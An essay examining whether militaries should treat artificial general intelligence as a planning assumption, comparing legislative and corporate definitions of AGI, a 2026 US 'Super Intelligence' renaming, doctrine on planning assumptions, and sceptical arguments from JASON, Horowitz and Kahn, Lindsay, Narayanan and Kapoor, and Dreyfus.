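# Should Militaries Plan on Artificial General Intelligence?

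## What AGI means, and what a planning assumption is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and governments have not agreed on a threshold for it. It still matters to defence ministries because they decide now what forces they will have in ten to thirty years. If AGI arrives by then, those forces might need far fewer intelligence analysts and staff officers, and they might face quite different attacks. Some defence writers want ministries to leave AGI out of these decisions, arguing that it draws money and attention from systems that work today. Others want ministries to plan on its arrival. A third group treats it as a contingency, likely enough to prepare for but too uncertain to build a force around.

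### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as recognising vehicles in images or guiding a drone to a target. To make a vehicle recogniser, engineers collect aerial photographs in which people have outlined every truck, then adjust the system until its outlines match the human ones. The finished system may find trucks faster than any analyst, but it cannot read the caption under the photograph. An army that also wants to translate intercepted radio traffic needs a second system.

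A general-purpose model is a single trained model that performs many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The user changes the task by changing the request. One model can translate the intercept, summarise it, and write a program to sort a thousand others like it. Most current models also take images, so the same model can often describe the trucks in the photograph.

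For decades "narrow" described practically every AI system in use and "general" described something hypothetical, so a planner could treat the word "general" as a sign of speculation. That no longer works, because a ministry can now buy a model whose *range* is general. People still dispute its *level*, meaning how well it does each task, how reliably, and for how long without supervision. A model can have an enormous range and still do a particular job worse than a trained sergeant, but people arguing about AGI in defence often treat range and level as the same thing.

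Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes its uses as command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence fusion. A platform can get that breadth by joining many narrow components, so its list of functions doesn't show how general any model inside it is.

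### Four definitions of AGI

Two members of the US Congress have tried to write AGI into defence law, and they defined it differently. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. Representative Pat Harrigan offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would amend the annual defence bill to set up an AGI preparedness initiative. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined AGI in its charter since 2018. The table compares these three definitions with the working definition in the opening paragraph.

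| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | What the system must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds's bill (U.S. Senate) | "Human intelligence" | Most cognitive tasks | The "potential" to match or exceed it |
| Harrigan's amendment (U.S. House of Representatives) | Human experts | "A wide variety of domains", with six areas named | Performance that matches or exceeds theirs |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Better performance than theirs, with a high degree of autonomy |
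| Working definition | Human experts | Most cognitive tasks | Performance that matches or exceeds theirs |

Rounds's definition is the loosest of the four because it includes the word "potential". It can cover a system that nobody has yet seen match a human at most tasks, if someone can argue that it could. Rounds also distinguishes AGI from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". The general-purpose models already on sale are plainly not narrow in this sense, but whether they are AGI depends on how one reads "potential".

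Harrigan's definition covers six areas, which seem to be those a security official would worry about: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications; offensive cyber operations; model autonomy; persuasion; research and development; and self-improvement. It leaves out ordinary staff work, which takes up most of a headquarters' day.

Suppose a late-2026 model writes software, proves theorems, drafts legal arguments and does most other desk-bound tasks as well as experts do, but its developer, as a precaution, kept material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data. The model comfortably meets Rounds's definition. It fails Harrigan's if a lawyer reads "including" to mean that a system must reach expert level in every area he named, because it cannot do what a weapons chemist does. A lawyer who reads the six areas as examples would probably let it through. The model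 may also fail OpenAI's test if firms find that they still need people to set its tasks and check the results from week to week. Three competent officials could therefore agree about what the model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

In December 2025 Congress avoided the problem by leaving the term undefined. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Much of the section follows Rounds's bill closely, and it repeats his definition of an "innovation ecosystem" word for word. But it omits his definition of AGI and instead defines "artificial intelligence", using a definition from an older statute.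 The committee therefore has to write policy for AGI without a definition of it in the law that created the committee.

If a planner writes "AGI by 2035" into a document, one colleague could say in 2035 that the prediction came true years ago, and another that it is nowhere near coming true. A prediction about a specific task is far easier to check, such as "by 2035, software will plan a brigade's resupply for a week without a human correcting it." Harrigan seems to have seen this problem, since his amendment would also have the Pentagon define its own tiers of AGI by capability, to inform what it buys.

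### "Super intelligence" as an official name

American defence documents from late 2026 use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, which misleads anyone who reads the term in its usual sense. Among researchers, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, well beyond AGI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change the same day.

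The new term covers the same systems as the old one. The order's definition, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, refers to the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Both a spam filter and the truck recogniser qualify. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advised its clients that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of the law. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. This may change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

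The administration justified the name by arguing that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". That fairly describes general-purpose models, but it is a weak reason for renaming everything, since the order gives the same name to systems that automate only a single task. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Agencies have also applied it unevenly. Giella found an Energy Department announcement about advancing "Super Intelligence" in which half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science still had "AI" in their titles.

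The Pentagon followed on 13 November, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. In Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The announcement included a logo and a web address but no new system, and the office's programmes, solicitations and partnerships continued unchanged. Vincent states that the new name does not mark a technological milestone. So the office's stated mission of an "SI-First" military means one that uses AI of any kind widely. The phrase is not evidence that the Pentagon is planning on AGI, let alone on superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

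### What planners mean by an assumption

"Assumption" has a stricter meaning in military planning than in everyday use. American doctrine, in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), defines it as a supposition that planners take as true, without positive proof, because planning cannot continue otherwise. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes an earlier edition to distinguish assumptions from facts. A fact is something known to be true, such as the verified position of an enemy unit, while an assumption is "a supposition about the current situation or future course of events" that planners use until they have the facts.

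A planning assumption must be valid, meaning logical and realistic, and necessary, meaning that planners cannot continue without it. Planners should drop a supposition that is probably true but makes no difference to the plan. If the plan depends on a supposition that nobody can defend as realistic, the plan itself has to change.

The claim that AGI will exist does badly on validity because it cannot be judged without a definition and a date. "Software will match expert imagery analysts at most of their work by 2035" can at least be debated. People on all sides of the dispute tend to overlook that necessity varies from one decision to the next. A ministry can resurface a runway without any view about AGI, but it cannot decide how many analysts to recruit into twenty-year careers without assuming something about what software will do in that time.

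For a decision like the second one, a planner who leaves AGI out is still assuming something about AI. If the ministry keeps today's ratio of analysts to satellites, it assumes that software will help about as much in 2045 as it does now. This assumption is easy to miss because nobody wrote it down. Planners who leave AGI out need not assume that AI stands still. They can assume only steady improvement in the systems a ministry can already buy. But that is also an assumption about AI in 2045, and it has to pass the same two tests.

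Under JP 5-0, planners should also never assume away an adversary's capabilities or count on unrealistic friendly ones. A ministry that dismisses the chance of a rival's AGI may be making the first mistake, and one that expects its own AGI to make up for a shortage of pilots risks making the second. An officer could therefore follow the doctrine while being sceptical that their own military will have AGI and preparing for a rival to have it.

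JP 5-0 is an imperfect guide here because it covers campaigns and operations, where staff can often confirm an assumption within weeks by sending a drone to look. People who plan forces for 2045 must commit most of the money before anyone can know whether their assumptions are true.

### From threat estimate to fielded unit

Militaries use these longer-range assumptions in capability development, the process of deciding what they must be able to do and then buying, building, staffing and training for it. Countries organise this process differently, but the order of steps is much the same everywhere.

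Planning starts with an estimate of the threat. Suppose intelligence staff judge that by 2040 a rival will have several hundred mobile missile launchers and will hide them among decoys. Planners turn that into a requirement, which states what the force must be able to do, such as finding most of the launchers within ten minutes of their leaving cover. They then compare the requirement with what the present force can do to identify any gap. New equipment is only one way to fill it. American planners work through a checklist of doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, and facilities, and sometimes better training alone is enough.

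The ministry then budgets for the equipment. It enters the cost in a spending programme that runs several years ahead (five in the United States), where satellites for finding launchers compete for money with artillery shells and barracks, and the legislature approves the funds. Next, the military buys the equipment, usually through a contract, prototypes, tests and a production run. The last step is fielding, in which the unit receives the equipment, learns to use and repair it, and works out procedures for it. The military doesn't gain the capability until the unit has done this. For a major weapon, the whole sequence often takes more than a decade.

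Beliefs about AI can enter at each of these steps. Intelligence staff have to guess how convincing the decoys will be if the rival uses AI to place them. The ten-minute requirement makes sense only if software screens the images first. In the budget, data centres compete with analysts' salaries. The contract may tie the unit to one model for fifteen years or let it switch to a better one each year, and that choice determines how much harm a wrong guess about AI will do later. Beliefs that enter early are the hardest to remove. If a ministry closes its school for imagery analysts in 2030 because it expects machines to do the work, it cannot produce experienced analysts in 2036 when the machines turn out to do it poorly.

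### AGI as a goal, a forecast and a threat

The phrase "planning for AGI" covers three activities, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A ministry can treat AGI as a goal, and spend money to develop it or to make sure that it can obtain AGI from the companies that do. It can also treat AGI as a forecast, and recruit fewer people or order different equipment because it expects AGI to be available by some date. Or it can treat AGI as a threat, and prepare for an adversary who has it.

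Rounds's bill contains material for all three. His committee would have written a strategy for adopting AGI, with funding tools such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees, which treats AGI as a goal. It would have studied the trajectory of AI models, chips and infrastructure. Such a study can inform a forecast, but it becomes a forecast for planning only when somebody changes the size of a force because of it. The committee would also have followed adversaries' progress and devised "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies", which treats AGI as a threat. Section 1535 and Harrigan's amendment mix the same activities, so a legislator can vote for either without saying whether he or she has in mind a goal, a forecast or a threat.

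Pursuing AGI as a goal, sizing a force on it, and preparing for a hostile one need very different evidence. To justify AGI as a goal, a ministry has to show that its money would produce something companies would not have developed and sold to it anyway. It can do that without knowing when AGI will arrive. Sizing a force on AGI requires a date and a level of performance, with high confidence in both, because the ministry saves on analysts only if the machines arrive in time and can do the work. Preparing for a hostile AGI may be sensible even at quite low odds, provided that the harm would be severe and the preparation is cheap, just as armies train for chemical attacks they do not expect.

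One person can therefore consistently accept one of these uses and reject the others. A general might think AGI unlikely before 2045, refuse to cut any battalions in anticipation of it, see no point in a Pentagon project to build it, and still pay for war games in which the other side has it. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 might oppose the Pentagon project just as firmly, because she thinks companies will build AGI without it. Evidence that today's models make serious errors in military planning is a strong reason not to size a force on AGI in the near future, but a much weaker reason not to prepare for a rival's AGI in 2040. People who cite such errors as a reason to drop the whole subject have usually argued against only one of the three uses.

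## The case for leaving AGI out of defence plans

Most people who want defence ministries to leave AGI out of their plans are keen on military AI. They think armed forces make poor use of the AI they could already buy, and that planning around hypothetical AGI makes this worse.

### JASON's advice to the Pentagon in 2017

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gave the Pentagon an early version of this advice. JASON is a group of independent scientists who study technical questions for the US government. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked it to explain recent advances in AI, say how they might relate to AGI, and advise on basic research. The office itself leaned towards pursuing AGI. In its request, the office complained that robots worked well in tidy settings but badly in the uncertain ones that matter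 to militaries, and concluded that "we must develop the science base" for general machine intelligence.

The request contained four questions. Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way? Could machines reason and plan in open, partly known settings? Did scientists understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would trust and that could represent their users' goals? Could anyone verify that such systems would behave correctly?

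JASON's answers were mostly negative. It said AI was making enormous progress, but "in a domain specific manner". Deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on large data sets, worked in some open settings such as city driving, but JASON saw no element of general intelligence in that. It thought systems that represent their users' goals had considerable potential, but that scientists did not know how to make users trust a machine. It called verification methods immature.

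JASON concluded that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the Pentagon's mission. The defence strategy at the time sought an advantage over major rivals through means such as faster-than-human reactions and cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and JASON found that none of its main elements depended on advances in AGI. It therefore advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to give significant support to AI that helps people do their jobs. This advice covered unclassified basic research. JASON did not consider how many analysts to recruit or what a rival might field, so its report is more relevant to whether the Pentagon should pursue AGI than to whether AGI will arrive or pose a threat. JASON also thought AGI would plainly matter to the Pentagon "if it were to advance significantly", a qualification that people who cite the report tend to omit.

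JASON's scepticism came partly from the history of games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by very fast search. A newspaper article that year predicted that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016 using neural networks and search, but it could only play Go. JASON expected special-purpose techniques to keep achieving feats that had seemed to need general intelligence.

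That expectation proved wrong. JASON thought that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", yet developers used deep learning to make today's general-purpose models. JASON described a street scene with an accordion player and said that machines of the time could not answer whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. A current model that takes images can easily discuss this question. JASON correctly allowed that a large enough data set might make this possible, but it greatly underestimated how much the method would achieve.

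Military use of AI has also changed since JASON's report. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose model, through the Maven platform in Operation Epic Fury. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites an official for that figure, which refers to the Pentagon's generative AI portal. JASON had also relied on the first report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study, which found no machines with lasting goals of their own and expected none soon. In November 2026, Stanford HAI wrote on its *Inside the AI Index* page that the third AI100 report found a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

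JASON's engineering warnings have held up better than its forecast. It found neural networks weak on what it called the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It also warned that a product that meets 80% of a need may satisfy a commercial buyer, but many military uses require all of it. The funding advice may even have been sound, because companies paid to develop general-purpose models that the Pentagon could then buy, though JASON did not give this reason.

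### Using the AI that exists

By 2025 sceptics could no longer argue that AI advanced only one domain at a time, so they needed other arguments. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) accept that AI is very powerful but oppose a rush to build AGI. They describe policymakers in Washington as imagining a race with a finish line, where the winner takes everything. Their examples include Senator Rounds's bill and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

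Horowitz and Kahn object that researchers cannot agree on what would count as AGI, and that inventions seldom bring much benefit when they are first made. Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but cars took decades to become common, and Ford came to dominate the market through its production methods rather than its engines. If AI spreads in the same way, countries will gain most by putting it to use quickly, which Horowitz and Kahn think China's government understands better than their own.

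They would train public employees to use AI and to resist automation bias, the tendency to overestimate a machine's accuracy. They would also modernise the government's data and computing, and spend billions on procurement over a few years, especially at the Pentagon. Many of the uses they propose are dull, such as predictive maintenance, supply chains and acquisition paperwork. I think their case is strongest here, because these uses are valuable whether or not AGI ever arrives. For example, a squadron that can predict which engine part will fail next month can keep more aircraft flying.

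Their claim that attention to AGI takes resources from this work is weaker. The essay documents a great deal of talk about AGI in hearings, bills and interviews, but identifies no adoption programme that lost money to it. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that officials need not stop thinking about AGI, and that some of the best policies for AI today, such as investment in chips and electricity, would also hasten more advanced systems. A ministry gives up nothing when one data centre serves both purposes, but it does give something up if it has forty engineers who understand machine learning and assigns half of them to study AGI.

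### What better machines leave to people

Horowitz and Kahn ask governments to adopt AI faster. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, is much warier of what happens when they do. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) starts from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that military writers use to describe a fight. Sensors now do much of the observing, and automated weapons do some of the acting. Lindsay treats AI as a prediction machine that uses statistics to fill in missing data. Sensors, automated weapons and AI do not supply judgment, by which he means the goals, values and preferences that guide the whole cycle.

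Suppose a model predicts that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy division by two days and will probably kill thirty civilians. Even if both estimates are excellent, a commander can't judge whether the delay is worth thirty lives without knowing what the government wants from the war. Lindsay argues that automated warfare will therefore depend more on people. Part of his case is that machines cannot grasp or care about a human situation, but even if a machine understood the situation perfectly, someone would still have to decide what the war was for.

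Lindsay also attacks the way people talk about AGI. Henry Kissinger and his co-authors wrote in a book on AI that leaders would be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, and also that machines would kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay cites the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and suggests that talk of AGI can therefore justify any policy. This argument seems hasty, because the two claims could be true of different wars, or of different sides in one war, and we can learn little from a muddled book about what engineers will build. Lindsay is right that AI firms, defence contractors and acquisition offices all profit from exaggeration, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the claims are false.

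Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in *all* areas, which is a far higher standard than matching experts at most cognitive tasks. A system that could do nearly all of a headquarters' paperwork would fail his test if it wrote novels no better than people do. His estimate therefore doesn't cover AGI in the weaker sense, which would already affect how many staff officers a ministry needs.

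The dangers he lists do not depend on AGI. They include leaders who miscalculate because they expect too much of AI, long wars that AI fails to win, officers who lose the habit of careful reading, and spending on AI at the expense of people. Some of these could result from the rapid adoption that Horowitz and Kahn recommend.

### A threshold that triggers nothing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) does not depend on AGI being far away. The two computer scientists imagine a more competent version of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released, and accept that it would arguably count as AGI. It would be superhuman at chess, for example, because it could download and run a chess program. They expect that it would still fail badly at many real-world tasks. They also expect that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason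 to act differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an observable goal, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb affected the war almost at once. They think AGI has neither an observable threshold nor an immediate effect. Definitions based on economic impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the world more than the machine. No laboratory could test whether a model outperforms medical researchers, because their work includes experiments on patients, which society won't let a model run alone. A military headquarters would face the same difficulty, because nobody can show that a model does a staff's job until commanders let it do that job with real units and real consequences. Tests of behaviour are easier to run, but developers can train a model to pass them without making it useful.

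Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the surroundings. People decide how much power to give a machine. A model that can plan an air campaign very well commands no aircraft until someone connects it to the squadrons. Before that happens, organisations must develop products, train staff and change their procedures. In a longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades.

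This is a strong argument against using the word "AGI" in a plan. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) adds that researchers dispute even its component ideas, "intelligence" and "generality". The argument is much weaker against planning for very capable AI, because a planner can instead name a task whose completion can be checked, such as resupplying a brigade.

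Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they do not analyse military AI. This omission matters because an army may discover that its rival adopted a technology faster only when it loses a battle, whereas a company that adopts late loses customers but can often catch up. They also admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and they want early warning of it.

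### The shared argument

These authors disagree about a good deal, but together they supply one argument for leaving AGI out:

1. AI improves step by step, and a system that matches experts at most cognitive tasks is unlikely to appear within the planning period. *(Technology)*
2. No observable threshold separates AGI from the systems before it, so planners cannot tie a decision to its arrival. *(Technology, and how people measure it)*
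3. A machine changes what a military can do only after the organisation has adopted it, which takes years or decades however capable the machine is. *(Institutions)*
4. The course of a war depends heavily on human judgment and politics, which better machines do not replace. *(Institutions)*
5. Money, skilled staff and leaders' attention are scarce, and planning on AGI takes them away from adopting the AI that exists. *(Institutions)*

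So a ministry should leave AGI out of its planning assumptions and work on adoption.

No author needs all five premises. Lindsay relies mainly on 1 and 4, Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 and 3, and Horowitz and Kahn on all but 4. The conclusion can also hold without premise 1. If a military takes twenty years to absorb a new kind of machine, AGI in 2030 would hardly change the force it needs in 2045.

### After the progress of 2026

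Premise 1 has held up worst. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still suffered from shallow reasoning and brittle generalisation, as they had in 2022. Models have since beaten human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, the best scores rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Good test results don't show that models can do a job, but they make the models' reasoning hard to call shallow.

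Two of the sceptics have adjusted their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still hold premise 3, that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They also keep a smaller claim about the technology, that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. Judging an enemy's intentions seems closer to an open-ended task, so this claim matters to a defence ministry for as long as it stays true.

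Premise 3 also has support from inside defence. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants. GenAI.mil's two million users show that a military can hand out a tool quickly, but not that any unit has reorganised its work around it.

Premises 2 and 4 do not depend on how good the models are, so higher scores do not weaken them. Premise 5 has become more awkward to state. AGI is the explicit goal of OpenAI and much of the research community, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, and general-purpose models are a product of that effort. A military that follows Horowitz and Kahn's advice to adopt the best existing AI is therefore partly buying the results of a pursuit they call a delusion.

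The institutional claim survives, but *The missing quadrant* uses it differently. It objects equally to the expectation that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and to the assumption that existing organisations cannot change. In medicine, for example, a sceptic may answer predictions of rapid cures by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree, and then ask how regulators could make the trials faster. A ministry that needs five years to test and approve a model could ask the same about its own rules. How much reform is worthwhile depends on how capable it expects models to become. On this view, slow adoption seems to be a reason to start preparing early.

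The agreement behind premise 3 also covers only a limited period. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) set out what the sceptics share with the camp behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both expect AI to behave mostly like a normal tool *before* strong AGI, and to remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for uses that demand very high reliability. This helps a ministry decide what to buy next year, but it is almost no help in planning the force of 2045.

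### What a plan without AGI assumes

The main objection to this position is that leaving AGI out of a plan is also an assumption. Planners who leave it out when designing a force for 2045 are in effect assuming that AGI will not arrive by then, or will arrive and make no difference. Lindsay deserves credit for writing down his version of this assumption, with dates.

The assumption that AGI will not arrive in time is open to challenge. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, recalls that until recently strategists could laugh at people who worried about AGI. The experts' date may well be too early. A contributor to Lawfare, arguing against faith in imminent superintelligence, wrote that even a delay, such as one of a decade from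 2027, changes what governments should do. That is true for a government choosing this year's policy, but a defence ministry's planning period already includes 2037.

Sceptics can fairly answer that every plan leaves out countless possible events. Navies, for example, don't write down the assumption that no volcano will destroy their main port. A plan can reasonably omit an event that is very unlikely or would not change the plan. Sceptics who no longer think AGI is very unlikely can still argue that it would change little, because militaries would adopt it slowly. The plan's written assumption would then be that AGI may arrive, but that no military will have absorbed it deeply enough by 2045 to change the forces a country needs.

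I find this much easier to defend than putting the odds at zero. It is still a large claim, because it covers rivals' organisations as well as one's own for nearly twenty years. It also assumes that AGI would spread at the pace of earlier technologies, although a machine that did most expert work could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as cleaning data, connecting old software and rewriting manuals. It still could not make a general trust it or a legislature change procurement law. How long AGI would take to matter depends on how much of the usual delay comes from technical work the machine could do, and how much from people who have yet to be persuaded.

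## The argument that machines lack contextual understanding

Lindsay's view that machines cannot grasp a human situation is part of an argument more than sixty years old. The argument is that commanders constantly need contextual understanding and machines lack it. Contextual understanding is the ability to grasp what a situation means, even when facts are left unstated or the situation is unlike any met before. If the argument is right, a ministry that expects software to take over a headquarters' thinking will be disappointed, however fast the software becomes.

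Suppose an enemy column of forty vehicles halts two kilometres short of a bridge at four in the morning. A friendly brigade holds a town on the near bank, and civilians are still crossing from the far bank. The brigade commander can blow up the bridge, which would stop an attack but strand the civilians, or she can wait. To choose, she has to judge why the column halted.

### Dreyfus and the endless list of facts

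In the 1960s RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US military, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother worked there (Brey, 2001), to evaluate its AI programme. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold from lead. AI had likewise stalled after early successes, such as a program that proved 38 theorems in logic. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat a celebrated chess program.

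Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. A machine can weigh a horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checks every such possibility will never finish. If it ignores them all, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Dreyfus thought people keep these possibilities on the "fringes of consciousness" and notice when one of them matters.

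The commander at the bridge has the same problem. Her staff have recorded the number of vehicles and the weight the bridge can bear. The column could have halted because the enemy's president may sign a ceasefire at noon, or because its colonel grew up in the town, but nobody has recorded either fact.

A programmer might reply that the machine needs a rule for picking out relevant facts. Dreyfus answered that it would then need another rule for choosing that rule, and so on endlessly, unless a person stepped in. He also thought that interpreting context was circular. Fuel trucks moving forward look like preparation for an attack if the halt is threatening, and the halt looks threatening if the trucks are preparing for an attack. People get out of this circle by settling only as much as the decision requires and leaving the rest vague, which Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do.

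Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could make no real progress on informal activities such as translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns. He was wrong, since models running on digital computers now do all three. He also observed that people learn such activities from examples rather than rules, whereas the programs he criticised consisted of rules. That diagnosis has held up better, because today's models learn from examples too, though he had expected success to require "computers of an entirely different sort".

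AI researchers disliked the paper. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments". But Dreyfus's practical advice was moderate. He wanted people to structure a problem and machines to work out the details, which is close to what armed forces now call human-machine teaming.

### The frame problem

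In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty the frame problem, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. To describe actions in formal logic, they had to state everything an action left unchanged as well as what it changed. In one example, a program could not conclude that a man who had looked up a number still had a telephone until they added a statement saying so.

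A programmer might need *n* × *m* statements to specify what each of *n* actions leaves unchanged among *m* facts that can change. A brigade with 100 possible actions and 1,000 changeable facts could need 100,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial, such as "halting the column does not change the depth of the river". Logicians have largely solved this narrow version of the problem by having programs treat facts as unchanged unless there is a reason to conclude otherwise.

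Philosophers later used the same name for the broader problem of relevance that Dreyfus had described. When the column halts, the commander should revise her estimate of when an attack might come. She can ignore the price of diesel in the enemy's capital, unless the column stopped because unpaid fuel drivers have gone on strike. She therefore can't rely on a fixed list of topics to decide in advance what to ignore.

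Large language models avoid part of this difficulty because they do not depend on a handwritten list of what matters. A model trained on thousands of accounts of war may well mention a possible fuel shortage unprompted. It still cannot use a fact that nobody has given it, such as a remark about the colonel's childhood that an officer overheard in a canteen, but neither can a human officer who joined the headquarters yesterday. This is a limit on access to information more than on understanding, and a ministry can reduce it by recording more of what its people know.

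### Ranking tasks by uncertainty

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, expressed the general worry as a ranking of tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Her ranking, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Chatham House, 2017), builds on an older scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It rises from tasks that require skill to those that require rules, then knowledge, and finally expertise.

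Cummings thinks that machines are best at skills and can follow rules where designers have foreseen the conditions, but that people keep the advantage as uncertainty grows. At the bridge, keeping a drone's camera on the lead vehicle is a skill, because the adjustments are quick and almost automatic. Sending an alert whenever armour comes within ten kilometres follows a rule. Working out from incomplete reports why the column stopped takes knowledge, and doing so in minutes, when the reports conflict and nobody has seen a similar case, takes expertise.

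The ranking is a sensible guide to buying conventional automation, but it fits less well now that machines do much desk work well and still lack many physical skills. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, by William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI does nearly everything that takes thinking but little of what people and animals do "without thinking". It also cites the military analyst Jack Watling, who doubts that autonomous systems will soon match the movements of an infantry section. A model can now write a competent list of reasons for the halt, but a robot would struggle to follow soldiers through the rubble beside the bridge. The useful part of Cummings's scheme seems to be uncertainty, which can be as high for a skill as for a strategic decision.

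### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022) is by Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, the sceptic of AGI from the previous section. They argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction needs, both of which are often lacking in war.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, describes judgment as specifying the payoffs, or how much each outcome is worth. Prediction, as in Lindsay's later essay, includes both recognising a tank and forecasting an attack.

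Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent chance of an attack across the bridge, and blowing up the bridge would certainly prevent it. The expected harm of waiting is 0.3 × *L*, where *L* is the harm of losing the town, and the harm of demolition is *C*, the harm of stranding the civilians. If the commander thinks losing the town would be ten times as bad as stranding the civilians, she should blow up the bridge. If she thinks it would be only twice as bad, she should wait. A better model might change the 30 percent estimate, but it would not determine the ratio of *L* to *C*.

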